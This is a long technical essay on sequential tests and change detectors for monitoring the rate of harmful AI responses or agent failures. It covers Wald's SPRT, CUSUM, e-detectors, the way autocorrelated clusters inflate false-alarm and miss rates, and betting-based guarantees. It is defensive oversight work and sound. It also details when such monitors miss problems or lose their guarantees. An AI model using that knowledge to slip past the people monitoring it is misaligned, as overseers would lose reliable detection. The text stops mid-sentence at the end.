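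As with dependent data, Wald's bounds on the error rates still hold if the expected probabilities are correct, but his formulas for the test's average length can't be used unchanged.

#### Bristol and Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the method to past data from two British medical scandals: the high death rate among babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. In Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, which supplied national figures for comparison. For deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, it could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. They also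 examined a group of London heart surgeons and found no significant departure from expectation.

The 12-year range for Shipman shows how much depends on the expected rates, which also determine how many innocent doctors a test flags. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British public inquiry, describes a CUSUM analysis of 1,009 family doctors, of whom 12 crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. Eleven worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average, which could explain the deaths. The twelfth was Shipman, whom the method would have flagged about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. A better model of expected deaths might have prevented some of the other alarms, but the investigators had to look into the cases to tell them apart.

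*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared the risk-adjusted SPRT with official assessments of heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts, using 23,020 admissions between 2002 and 2007. The test ran in yearly increments, with error targets of 5% and 10% and an alternative hypothesis of doubled odds of death. It raised alerts in six of 83 hospital-years, at three hospitals, while the state's reports identified five, at two hospitals.

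CUSUM can use the same adjusted factors. Steiner and colleagues developed that version in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000), using heart-surgery records in which 461 patients (6.6%) had died within 30 days. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, explains that resetting at zero lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a series of good results.

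Risk adjustment changes what the test measures. When dangerous prompts become more common, the adjusted test correctly shows that the model handles them no worse than before, yet users receive more than twice as many harmful responses. An operator who has promised to keep the overall rate of harmful responses below a limit also needs an unadjusted test.

### E-detectors

Calibrating a CUSUM threshold requires knowing the distribution of the data before the change. This distribution is simple when responses are independent and show the monitored behaviour at a 1% rate, but many quality scores follow no standard distribution. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors need only a description of acceptable data, such as "scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of at most 0.2".

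They build on the e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at one and has an expected value of at most one at any stopping time if the data are acceptable. Wald's likelihood ratio is an example. The operator starts a new e-process at every observation and adds up the current values of all of them. After n observations, this total M contains n e-processes, each worth at most one on average, so its expected value is at most n. The same holds at a stopping time τ that depends on the data:

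E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ].

This inequality defines an e-detector. If the operator raises the alarm when M reaches 6,400, the left side is at least 6,400 at the alarm, so the average time to false alarm is also at least 6,400. The operator can therefore set the threshold without simulation.

For the chatbot, the calculation is as short as CUSUM's. After each response, the operator adds 1 to the previous total and multiplies the result by 3 or 0.98. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an established alternative to CUSUM. Its bound also covers streams whose conditional rate varies but never exceeds 1%. At a constant 1%, a threshold of 6,400 gives an actual average of about 9,200 responses before a false alarm, because the total overshoots the threshold.

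Taking the largest e-process instead of the sum gives a CUSUM-style e-detector. With the same threshold, it can never raise the alarm before the sum does, because the largest term can't exceed the total. In the example, using the guaranteed threshold of 6,400 instead of the calibrated 44 would add about 380 responses to CUSUM's delay. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the operator can't calibrate the threshold.

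The rate after the change is usually unknown too. An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the operator can run detectors designed for 2%, 3% and 10% and raise the alarm when their average reaches the threshold. Using the largest value at each moment instead would generally break the guarantee. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between acceptable and unacceptable data.

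Shin and colleagues tried a mixture of this kind on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They used the points margin in each game and assumed only that it was below 80 in either direction. They treated an average margin of −1 or less as poor and wanted to detect a rise above +1. With a threshold of 1,000, which allows at most one false alarm in more than ten regular seasons on average, the procedure detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the team's star player, LeBron James, returned in 2014.

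The bound on false alarms requires no assumption about when the change happens or what the data look like afterwards. The bounds on detection delay require further assumptions, including that the data after the change are independent of those before it and have a stable distribution. An operator can therefore rely on the stated time to false alarm in more situations than on the stated detection delay.

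## What autocorrelation does to the error rates

The error rates of Wald's test and the average time to a false alarm of a CUSUM both rest on the assumption that responses are independent. Harmful responses often arrive in clusters, for instance when a user repeats a prompt that has just worked. A test that treats each one as independent evidence raises too many false alarms and also misses more bad models.

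### Counting the same evidence twice

The simplest model of clustering is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of a harmful response depends only on whether the previous response was harmful. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, describe the chain by its long-run rate p and the correlation ρ between neighbouring responses. The probability of a harmful response is then

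- p(1 − ρ) after a harmless response
- p + ρ(1 − p) after a harmful one.

With a harmful-response rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive responses, the chance of a harmful response is 0.5% after a harmless one and 50.5% after a harmful one. After one harmful response, two more follow immediately about a quarter of the time (0.505² = 0.255). The long-run rate is still 1%, so the operator should accept this model.

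Wald's test raises the alarm if the first three responses are all harmful, because the likelihood ratio is then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which exceeds the boundary of 18. The probability of this start is one in a million if responses are independent, but about 1 in 400 in the chain. A run of three harmful responses beginning anywhere in the first 20 also raises the alarm. In the chain, the probability of such a run is about 2.6%, which is already about half of the 5% allowed for false alarms.

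Multiplying the individual probabilities of autocorrelated responses is wrong because the probability of a sequence is the product of conditional probabilities, each given the responses so far. Suppose the correlation between consecutive responses is 0.5 whether the rate of harmful responses is 1% or 3%. After a harmful response, the next one is harmful with probability 50.5% if the rate is 1% and 51.5% if it is 3%, so a second harmful response barely helps distinguish the two hypotheses.

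| Response | Factor assuming independence | Correct factor after a harmless response | Correct factor after a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Harmless | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

The correct likelihood ratio for three harmful responses at the start is 3 × 1.02 × 1.02, or about 3.1, so nearly all the evidence comes from the first response. Harmless responses are also autocorrelated, so a long run of them provides only about half as much evidence of harmlessness as Wald's test assigns to it.

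### Variance inflation

A rough estimate of the damage needs only the variance of the number of harmful responses. Let σ² be the variance of one label. In the two-state chain, labels k responses apart have correlation ρᵏ, so the variance of the count among n responses is

nσ² + 2σ²[(n − 1)ρ + (n − 2)ρ² + …].

When n is large, this is close to nσ²(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …), and summing the series gives

nσ² × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

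The last factor is the variance inflation factor, V. It is 1.5 at a correlation of 0.2 and 3 at a correlation of 0.5.

The diffusion approximation replaces the log ratio with a continuous random path that has the same average step and the same long-run variance. Correlation leaves the average step unchanged and multiplies the variance by V. For a path with average step −m and variance v per response, the power h in Wald's formula for the probability of each verdict is 2m/v. Independence makes h equal to 1 at the acceptable rate and −1 at the unacceptable rate, so correlation changes these to 1/V and −1/V. The false-alarm probability becomes

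(1 − A^(1/V)) / (B^(1/V) − A^(1/V)),

where A is 0.105 and B is 18. When V is 3, this is (1 − 0.472)/(2.621 − 0.472), or about 25%.

The approximation can be checked with an exact recursion, like the one for truncated tests, that also records whether the last response was harmful.

| Correlation | V | False alarms, approximate | False alarms, exact | Misses, approximate | Misses, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
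| 0 | 1 | 5% | 3.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 12% | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% | 14% | 36% | 36% |

The approximation is good for misses, but at a correlation of 0.5 it overestimates the false-alarm rate by a factor of nearly two. Like Wald's formulas, it ignores overshoot, and a real alarm often falls in the middle of a cluster. Even the lower figure of 14% is almost three times the target.

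Misses increase because clustered harmful responses leave longer gaps between clusters. On a model with a 3% rate of harmful responses, the first 111 responses are all harmless in about 18% of tests, compared with 3% if responses are independent. Every test that starts this way ends in acceptance, and these tests account for half of all misses.

#### Negative correlation

If a harmful response makes another one less likely, V falls below 1 and both error rates drop. This negative correlation must be weak when harmful responses are rare, because the probability of one harmful response following another can't be negative. At a rate of 1%, the correlation between neighbouring responses can't go below about −0.01.

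Common events can have stronger negative correlation. For a task that an agent completes about half the time, a correlation of −0.2 would reduce the nominal 5% and 10% error rates to roughly 1% and 3%, so the operator would review more runs than the error targets require. Small negative correlations can also add up. In the replayed suite of 55 prompts where the model always fails the last one, the correlation is only −1/54 at each lag up to 54, but together these correlations remove nearly all the random variation in the count.

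#### False alarms in a CUSUM

Clusters also shorten the time between a CUSUM's false alarms. Johnson and Bagshaw studied this problem in *The Effect of Serial Correlation on the Performance of CUSUM Tests* (1974). In *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures* (1980), Byrd used simulation to check their approximations to the time until an alarm. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) also found that correlation can substantially change how the charts behave. All three papers dealt with continuous measurements.

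Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the average number of observations before a false alarm for each of two charts for yes-or-no data, when 1% of items are defective. The first chart is a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 2.5%. The second counts the defective items in each block of 100 and raises an alarm at five or more.

| Correlation | CUSUM | Blocks of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 | 29,135 |
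| 0.05 | 18,465 | 16,957 |
| 0.2 | 6,988 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,271 | 1,925 |

A correlation of 0.05, which an operator could easily overlook, shortens the interval between false alarms by more than a third. A CUSUM designed for a larger rise, to 4%, is affected more because it reacts to smaller clusters. Its interval falls from 29,051 observations to 1,663 at a correlation of 0.5.

Grouping responses into blocks doesn't solve the problem by itself. The counts in separate blocks of 100 are nearly independent, but each count varies more than it would under the binomial distribution that the operator used to choose the alarm threshold of five.

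### Using the correct likelihood

Wald's bounds on the error rates still hold for dependent data if the operator multiplies the correct conditional factors. *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (2022) proves this for chains whose state is hidden. In the chatbot example, the hidden state might be whether the current user is trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The operator then has to sum the probabilities of all the hidden histories that could have produced the observed responses.

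That proof gives α and β as upper bounds on the false-alarm and miss rates. These bounds are a little too tight, because the chatbot test slightly exceeds its miss target even with independent responses, but Wald's bounds are still safe to use.

The correct test needs more responses to gather the same amount of evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, a model with no harmful responses passes after 222 responses, compared with 111 when responses are independent. Ignoring overshoot, the average length is about 440 responses at a 1% rate and 375 at 3%, roughly twice the independent figures of 216 and 181. The increase is smaller than the variance inflation factor of 3 because the correct likelihood depends mainly on how often clusters begin and largely ignores how long each one lasts, which carries almost no information about the rate.

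#### Phatarfod's tests for dependent observations

Calculating the test's average length and the chance of each verdict is harder than bounding the errors, because Wald's identity assumes independent steps. In *Sequential Tests for Normal Markov Sequence*, Phatarfod extends his 1965 result for Markov chains with finitely many states. To find the power h in Wald's formula, he multiplies each entry in the matrix of transition probabilities by the corresponding factor raised to the power h, then looks for the value of h at which the resulting matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.

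Phatarfod's method also applies to a test that uses the wrong factors. For the chatbot test that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5, it gives h ≈ 0.28 and a false-alarm rate of about 27%, which is no closer to the exact 14% than the diffusion approximation. Phatarfod notes that the simple formulas leave out the overshoot and the state in which the test stops. These omissions explain most of the difference.

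If normally distributed measurements have a known correlation ρ with their predecessors, an operator testing their mean can subtract ρ times the previous measurement from each new one. These differences are independent, so Wald's theory applies to them in full. They carry less information about the mean, so the test takes V times as long as it would with independent measurements of the same variance. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes three times as long, whereas the test on rare yes-or-no events takes only twice as long.

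#### Optimality in the limit

The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem generally fails for dependent data, because the next response can be more informative in some states than in others. Right after a harmful response, the next label carries hardly any information about the rate, so whether to continue should depend on the last response as well as the likelihood ratio. *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015) computed the best test for an observable two-state chain and found that it needs different thresholds in the two states. The difference shrinks as the error targets become stricter.

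Lai proved in 1981 that an SPRT with the correct likelihood is still nearly optimal when the error targets are very strict. His condition is that the average log-likelihood ratio per observation converges to a negative limit I₀ under the null hypothesis and a positive limit I₁ under the alternative. *Change, dependence, and discovery* explains that convergence alone gives only the weak result that no rival test is likely to finish in a fixed fraction of the SPRT's time. It doesn't guarantee that the SPRT's expected length is finite.

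For expected lengths, Lai used a stronger condition called r-quick convergence. Consider the last time at which the average log ratio is further than some small distance from its limit. With r = 1, the expected value of that time must be finite for every such distance. The smallest possible expected length is then approximately

|log β| / |I₀| under the null hypothesis and |log α| / I₁ under the alternative,

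and the SPRT achieves both in the limit. In the clustered chatbot example, I₀ is −0.0045 and I₁ is 0.0063.

Tartakovsky later relaxed the condition to cover data in which evidence accumulates at an uneven pace, for instance in proportion to the square of the number of observations. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) treats choices among more than two hypotheses. All these results concern error targets that shrink towards zero, so they can't be used to work out how far an SPRT is from the best test when the targets are 5% and 10%.

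### Choosing which responses to count

An operator who doesn't know the correct likelihood can choose observations that are closer to independent, usually whole conversations. SPRT-z uses the user as the unit and waits for each user's observation window to close. Xie argues for analysing a whole interaction as one unit, including the user's reactions and any tool output, because each step can influence the next.

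Suppose every conversation has ten responses and the chain starts afresh in each one. The operator has two simple options:

- Review one response chosen at random from each conversation. The original test then applies without change, but 216 reviewed responses represent 2,160 responses of traffic.
- Mark each conversation once, as containing a harmful response or not. The two response rates of 1% and 3% correspond to conversation rates of about 5.4% and 15.3%. The test takes about 41 conversations on average at the lower rate and 36 at the higher one, or roughly 410 and 360 responses.

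The second option uses about as many responses as the full Markov likelihood. Its error bounds don't depend on how harmful responses cluster within a conversation, provided the operator has set the conversation rates correctly. But converting a limit on harmful responses into a limit on harmful conversations does depend on the clustering. If 1% of responses were harmful and responses were independent, 9.6% of conversations would be harmful. An operator can avoid the conversion by defining the acceptable rate per conversation from the start.

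Both options require conversations to be independent. They may not be if one user opens several in an hour, or if a prompt that defeats the safeguards spreads among users. The operator could then treat each user, or each day, as one observation, but would have fewer observations.

If the stream has no natural divisions, an operator can space out the reviews instead. At a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, responses five apart have a correlation of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Reviewing every fifth response therefore gives a variance inflation factor of about 1.06 and, by the diffusion approximation, a false-alarm rate just under 6%. The test needs about as many reviews as before, but they span five times as much traffic. This suits a busy chatbot whose reviewers are the bottleneck, but it means a long wait for a decision on an agent that produces ten runs a day. Spacing fails if the correlation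 lasts much longer than the chain implies, as it would during a week-long server fault.

### Changing the test

Mousavi and Reynolds built a CUSUM from the Markov likelihood, using the four factors in the first table. It detected changes more efficiently than the other charts in their comparison, including ordinary charts with alarm limits adjusted for the correlation. They assume that the operator has enough earlier data to estimate the rate and the correlation accurately. They also assume that a rise in the rate leaves the correlation unchanged, but a new jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, could easily raise both.

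*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) weakens the first assumption by testing one class of Markov chains against another, so the null hypothesis can include many possible correlations. Its tests stop only to reject the null hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) monitors the running total of the observations and stops when it is further than a fixed margin from the dividing line. It derives the margin from general bounds on how far such totals can deviate, and it checks the total only at geometrically growing intervals, because fewer checks allow a narrower margin.

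The crudest correction keeps the original factors and widens the boundaries. *Markov sequential pattern recognition* (2004) adjusts the SPRT for the "effective amount of independent information" in dependent observations. In the chatbot example, three responses would count as one under the diffusion approximation. This is equivalent to tripling both boundaries for the log ratio, so the average test takes about three times as long.

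The table compares the remedies at a correlation of 0.5, with ten responses per conversation. All lengths are averages that ignore overshoot.

| Remedy | Responses reviewed at 1% / 3% | Traffic covered at 1% / 3% | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random response per conversation | 216 / 181 | 2,160 / 1,810 | Conversations are independent |
| One mark per conversation | 410 / 360 | 410 / 360 | Conversations are independent, and the limit is per conversation |
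| Every fifth response | 216 / 181 | 1,080 / 905 | Correlation dies out within five responses |
| Markov likelihood | 440 / 375 | 440 / 375 | The chain and its correlation are correct |
| Boundaries three times as wide | 650 / 540 | 650 / 540 | The variance inflation factor is correct |

Bibaut and colleagues offer tests for dependent data that begin checking only after a burn-in period, and the false-alarm rate approaches its target as that period gets longer. But their null hypothesis requires the conditional rate to stay at the acceptable value. In the clustered example, that rate jumps between 0.5% and 50.5%, so their guarantee doesn't apply.

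### Calibrating the boundary on replayed data

The remaining approach is to measure how often a boundary produces false alarms on realistic data. For the chatbot, the operator would collect conversations from a period when the model was acceptable, draw whole conversations at random with replacement, and join them into an artificial stream. After running the test on thousands of these streams, the operator can set the upper boundary at the value that 5% of the streams reach before acceptance. Shuffling individual responses instead of drawing whole conversations would break up the clusters and make the boundary too low.

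Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed this method to detect when a trained reinforcement learning agent starts to perform worse. Such agents learn by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. In one of their tasks, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah runs for episodes of 1,000 steps, and its rewards remain correlated for hundreds of steps. The correlations also vary with the point in the episode, so neither a two-state chain nor a single correlation figure could describe them.

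Greenberg and Mannor's calibration assumes that whole episodes are independent and have the same distribution, but doesn't assume this of the steps within an episode. They build artificial runs by drawing complete episodes from a reference set, apply the monitor at every planned check and record the smallest p-value in each run. They set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below it. Because the calibration includes every check, the monitor can raise an alarm in the middle of an episode. Greenberg and Mannor checked 10 to 40 times per episode.

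They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with a target of 5% false alarms in every 30 or 50 episodes. The observed rates were close to the target for all the monitors. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so its standard error is about two percentage points. This is good evidence that the calibration removes large errors like those in the table of false-alarm rates, but 100 runs are too few to distinguish a 5% rate from, say, 7%.

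#### Using correlation to detect changes faster

Averaging each episode into one number gives independent observations but discards information about the steps. Greenberg and Mannor's main test weights the rewards by the inverse of their covariance matrix, which gives less weight to noisy steps and accounts for correlations between steps. This test is the most powerful one when the rewards are normally distributed and all fall by the same amount.

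The gain was large in a pendulum-balancing task because some steps are up to 100,000 times as variable as others. The weighted test detected a 10% rise in the penalty for the agent's movements in every run, usually within a few episodes. A monitor based on the average reward detected nothing even when the penalty tripled. In some of the cheetah scenarios, the ordinary monitors performed better with 100 steps than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than signal.

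The weighting can also hurt performance. When the experimenters lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted test performed poorly. Running it in parallel with two other tests gave reasonable results in every scenario, and the calibration covers such combinations because it replays all the tests together.

The method needs a lot of reference data. Greenberg and Mannor used between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for the cheetah. A chatbot operator would need more than 300, because each response yields only a yes-or-no label and few responses are harmful. In the ten-response example, 300 conversations at the acceptable rate would include only about 16 with a harmful response, too few to show how large the clusters can get. Replaying acceptable data calibrates only the false-alarm rate. To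 estimate the miss rate, the operator also needs data from a bad model or an assumption about what its clusters would look like.

#### Correlated agent actions

Language-model agents raise the same problem. In *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) embed a secret statistical pattern, or watermark, in an agent's choice of actions so that the agent's owner can later recognise its behaviour. The detector counts how often the actions match the pattern. An, Park and colleagues reject the standard binomial test for this count because an agent's action depends on its previous ones, the watermark reuses the same pattern when the same recent actions recur, and the detector examines overlapping stretches of the record. These dependencies typically make the matches positively correlated, so the binomial test would underestimate the variance of the count and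 produce too many false positives.

Only the dependence between actions applies to agents in general, since the other two come from the watermark and its detector. An and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the binomial test's false-positive rate is inflated, but they don't report measuring it. Their experiments therefore show that an alternative works, but not how badly an ordinary monitor of agent actions would fail.

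Their alternative is to score the same record of actions with 1,000 random wrong keys and compare the true key's score with theirs. Every score comes from the same correlated record, so the comparison needs no model of the correlation. If the agent didn't use the true key, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, which gives an exact false-positive guarantee for a record of any length. This method doesn't work for a monitor of harmful actions, which has no secret key to replace. Its operator has to compare against other runs, as Greenberg and Mannor do, and those runs have to come from an agent that behaves like the one being monitored.

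## Guarantees that hold without independence: martingales and betting

A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring responses raises the false-alarm rate of Wald's test from 3.5% to 14%, but other kinds of dependence do not raise it. Treating the likelihood ratio as a gambler's wealth shows which kinds do. Most tests designed for continuous checking now use this idea.

### Ville's inequality

A bettor starts with $1 and bets on each response before the reviewer labels it. The odds are fair for a model with a 1% rate, so a $1 stake on "harmful" pays back $100 if the response is harmful and nothing if it is harmless. The bettor stakes 2/99 of their money on each response. After a harmless response, they have 97/99 of what they had. After a harmful one, they also collect 200/99 of what they had, which triples their money. These are the factors of 0.98 and 3 in Wald's test, so the bettor's wealth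 always equals the likelihood ratio λ.

If the rate is 1%, the bets are fair, so the expected wealth after the next response equals the current wealth. A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that starts at 1 and never falls below zero is a test martingale. If some bets are worse than fair, the expected wealth can fall but never rise, and the process is a supermartingale.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. Suppose the bettor goes home as soon as they have $c. Neither the bets nor going home can raise their expected wealth, so after n responses it is still at most $1. The bettor has at least $c if they have gone home and at least zero otherwise. Therefore

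c × P(wealth has reached c by response n) ≤ 1,

and since this holds for every n, it also holds without a limit on the number of responses.

Ville's inequality gives the 5.6% limit on false alarms in the chatbot example when c = 18, and a 5% limit when c = 20. Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, notes that Wald reached a consistent result by adding up the probabilities of whole streams. Ville's proof makes weaker assumptions about the data, because each bet only has to be fair or unfavourable to the bettor given what has happened so far.

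### The condition on the conditional rate

Let x be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The factor by which a response multiplies λ is then

1 + s(x − p₀), where s = (p₁ − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)).

For rates of 1% and 3%, s is about 2.02. If r is the conditional rate, x has an expected value of r and the expected multiplier is

1 + (r − p₀)(p₁ − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)).

This is at most 1 whenever r is at most p₀. The limit on false alarms therefore holds for any stream whose conditional rate never exceeds 1%. The rate can drift between 0.2% and 1%, vary with the time of day or depend on earlier responses in any way, and the operator doesn't need to model these changes.

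A long-run average below 1% is not enough for the guarantee to hold. In the chain with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional rate rises to 50.5% after a harmful response. The expected multiplier for the next response is then about 2, which makes that bet very favourable to the bettor.

Small, short breaches weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If the conditional rate rises to 1.5% for at most 50 responses, each has an expected multiplier of at most 1.0101. Together they multiply expected wealth by at most 1.0101⁵⁰, or about 1.65, so the 5% limit becomes 8.3%. In the clustered chain, every harmful response brings another factor of 2, so the limit soon becomes useless.

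The conditional rate also depends on how the operator picks responses to label. If each labelled response is drawn at random from all of that day's traffic, the chance of drawing a harmful one equals the harmful share of that traffic, even if harmful responses cluster within the day. The guarantee then requires only that this share stays at or below 1% every day.

The multiplier formula also works for scores between 0 and 1. If reviewers grade the severity of each response and the acceptable average is 0.2, the operator can replace p₀ with 0.2 and choose any s from 0 to 5, the range that keeps the multiplier from going negative. The limit on false alarms holds as long as the conditional mean never exceeds 0.2, whatever the distribution of the scores. The choice of s affects only how fast the test detects a problem.

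### Betting on several rates at once

A bettor who always backs a rate of 3% tends to lose money if the true rate is 1.5%, because λ drifts downwards. In that case, the probability that λ ever reaches 20 is at most about 36%. If the true rate is far above 3%, the bettor wins, but more slowly than someone backing a higher rate.

In 1970 Herbert Robbins published a remedy, the mixture SPRT, which divides the starting money among many alternatives. Suppose the bettor puts 50 cents into an account that backs 1.5% and 50 cents into one that backs 3%. If the true rate is 1%, each account is a martingale, so their total is too, and Ville's inequality applies without a correction for using two bets. The total reaches $20 by the time either account has grown 40-fold.

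If we ignore overshoot, the divided bet takes at most about 3,400 responses on average to raise an alarm when the true rate is 1.5%. At 2%, it takes at most about 1,170, compared with 1,520 for a bettor who backs only 3%. At 3%, it takes at most 280, compared with 228 for that bettor. The false-alarm limit still holds for any stream whose conditional rate never exceeds 1%, as long as every account backs a rate above 1%.

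The general version spreads the money over a continuous range. For independent normal observations with variance 1 and a null hypothesis of zero mean, Robbins used normal weights with mean zero and variance τ². If S is the sum of the first n observations, the total wealth is

(1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp( τ²S² / (2(1 + nτ²)) ).

For a 5% false-alarm limit and τ = 0.1, this reaches 20 when S is 3.7 standard deviations from zero after 100 observations, 3.0 after 1,000 and 3.3 after 10,000. An ordinary two-sided test requires 1.96 at each of these sample sizes. The required distance eventually grows in proportion to √(log n), faster than the √(2 log log n) growth of the peaks that cause false alarms in a repeated ordinary test.

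A bettor can also adapt the stake instead of dividing the money. In 1972, Robbins and David Siegmund proposed estimating the parameter from earlier observations and betting on that estimate. The bets remain fair because the bettor fixes each stake before seeing the next observation. For the chatbot, the estimate must never go below 1%, or the bettor would profit from a model with an unusually low rate. Bibaut and colleagues explain that, for normal data observed continuously, dividing the money with normal weights is the same as betting at each moment on the posterior mean, the weighted average after Bayes' rule has updated the weights.

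*Always Valid Inference*, by Ramesh Johari and colleagues, applied the mixture SPRT to online experiments. They used normal weights centred on zero because most product changes have small effects. Their software can report an always-valid p-value, equal to 1 divided by the current wealth. If there is no effect, the probability that this p-value ever falls to 5% or below is at most 5%, so users can watch it and stop whenever they like.

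### Effects too small to matter

Given enough data, the mixture SPRT detects any effect, however small. In Shim's example, an advertising campaign raises the click-through rate by 0.1%, which may be too little to cover the campaign's cost. The truncated mixture SPRT therefore widens the null hypothesis to include any effect θ between −δ and δ, where δ is the smallest effect of practical importance. "Truncated" here means that the mixing distribution is cut off at ±δ.

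Shim gives the alternative hypothesis normal weights over all effects, and the null hypothesis the same weights restricted to the range from −δ to δ. The ratio of the two average likelihoods simplifies to

Λ = (prior probability that |θ| < δ) / (posterior probability that |θ| < δ),

where both probabilities come from the unrestricted normal weights, before and after seeing the data. With a 5% target, the test rejects the null hypothesis once the probability of a negligible effect has fallen to one twentieth of its starting value.

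Shim simulated independent normal data with known variance, using 2,000 streams for each setting and limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations. For true effects of up to 80% of δ, the false-alarm rate never exceeded its target of 1%, 5% or 10%. The test was less powerful and slower than the ordinary mixture SPRT for effects just above δ, but nearly as good for large effects when δ was small. In a variant whose alternative put weight only on effects outside ±δ, the false-alarm rate often exceeded the target.

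The general guarantee is weaker than Shim claims, because Ville's inequality limits only the average false-alarm rate over the restricted weights. Shim argues that Λ is a supermartingale for every negligible effect, which would require its expected value to be at most 1 for each. But that expected value averages exactly 1 over the restricted weights and is higher for effects near ±δ than near zero, so it must exceed 1 for some negligible effects.

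If δ equals the standard deviation of the weights, the prior probability of a negligible effect is 68%, and the test rejects when that probability falls to 3.4%. For effects just below δ, this is almost the same in large samples as repeating an ordinary one-sided test at the 3.4% level after every observation. If the effect is close enough to δ and the run is long enough, the probability of a false alarm can be arbitrarily close to 1. The simulations did not cover effects between 80% and 100% of δ, where this matters most.

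The chatbot's operator would need a one-sided version, since only an excessive rate is a problem. Shim's first attempt lost almost all control of false alarms when δ was small. A second kept false alarms below the target in simulations but has no proof. More simply, the operator can set p₀ to the highest rate that is still unimportant and bet only on rates above it. The condition on the conditional rate then covers every lower rate too.

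### E-processes and confidence sequences

Sometimes the null hypothesis includes so many kinds of data that no single bet is fair for all of them. For example, the operator might accept any two-state chain in which the long-run rate of harmful responses is 1%, whatever the correlation. One solution is to divide the likelihood under a chosen alternative by the largest likelihood that any acceptable chain gives to the same data. If the true chain is acceptable, this ratio never exceeds the likelihood ratio against the true chain, which is a test martingale. The expected value of the ratio is therefore at most 1 whenever the operator stops.

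This makes the ratio an e-process, although it need not be a martingale or even a supermartingale. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. This test works with the clusters that make the simpler bet fail, but detection is slower because the denominator uses the correlation that best fits the data.

Operators often want to display a range for the harmful rate as well as a verdict. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of containing the true value only at one sample size chosen in advance. To build a confidence sequence, the operator imagines a separate bettor betting against each possible rate and, after each response, keeps the rates whose bettors have never reached $20.

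Suppose 10 of the first 1,000 responses are harmful, and each bettor spreads their money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%. The rates not yet ruled out run from about 0.2% to 2.8%. The usual exact interval for a fixed sample of 1,000 runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so being able to check the results at any time nearly doubles the width. Concentrating the bets on low rates would narrow the interval. Because these bettors bet on rates both above and below each candidate, the guarantee requires the conditional rate to stay constant.

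Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that much of the earlier work in their field had used ordinary confidence intervals repeatedly. A Markov decision process models a system in which each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities. Researchers who didn't know these probabilities would sample the system, calculate intervals and sample again if the result was too imprecise, using the full error allowance in every round. Kueffner and colleagues point out that, because of the law of the iterated logarithm, some stopping rules based on the data will, with probability one, return an interval that excludes the true value.

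The software uses several kinds of confidence sequence, including some based on betting, and needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method. Part of this gain comes from a new hypothesis test and a better way of combining sampling with calculation. Still, the result shows that continuous checking with a guarantee need not require more data than the unsound method it replaces.

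### Large-sample guarantees for other kinds of data

Betting on scores requires known limits on the scores, and the exact normal mixture requires normal data. Many measurements, such as the time a model takes to respond, meet neither requirement. According to Bibaut and colleagues, analysts have usually had to choose between tests that assume a particular distribution, which raise too many false alarms when the assumption is wrong, and tests based on general probability bounds, which are slow to reach a decision.

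In their own tests, Bibaut and colleagues apply the normal mixture to other data after a burn-in. The analyst scales each observation by its standard deviation, estimated from earlier data, and starts checking only after a set number of observations. By then, the running total behaves much like a total of normal observations. Since the test can't raise an alarm during the burn-in, its threshold can be lower than 20. Bibaut and colleagues calculate this threshold from the exact crossing probability for Brownian motion, the continuous random path that such totals approach.

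The tests require a constant conditional mean under the null hypothesis, a scaled conditional variance that stabilizes, and extreme values that are not too common. They are two-sided, so unlike the one-sided bet on harmful responses, they can reject a model whose rate has fallen.

Both main guarantees are asymptotic:

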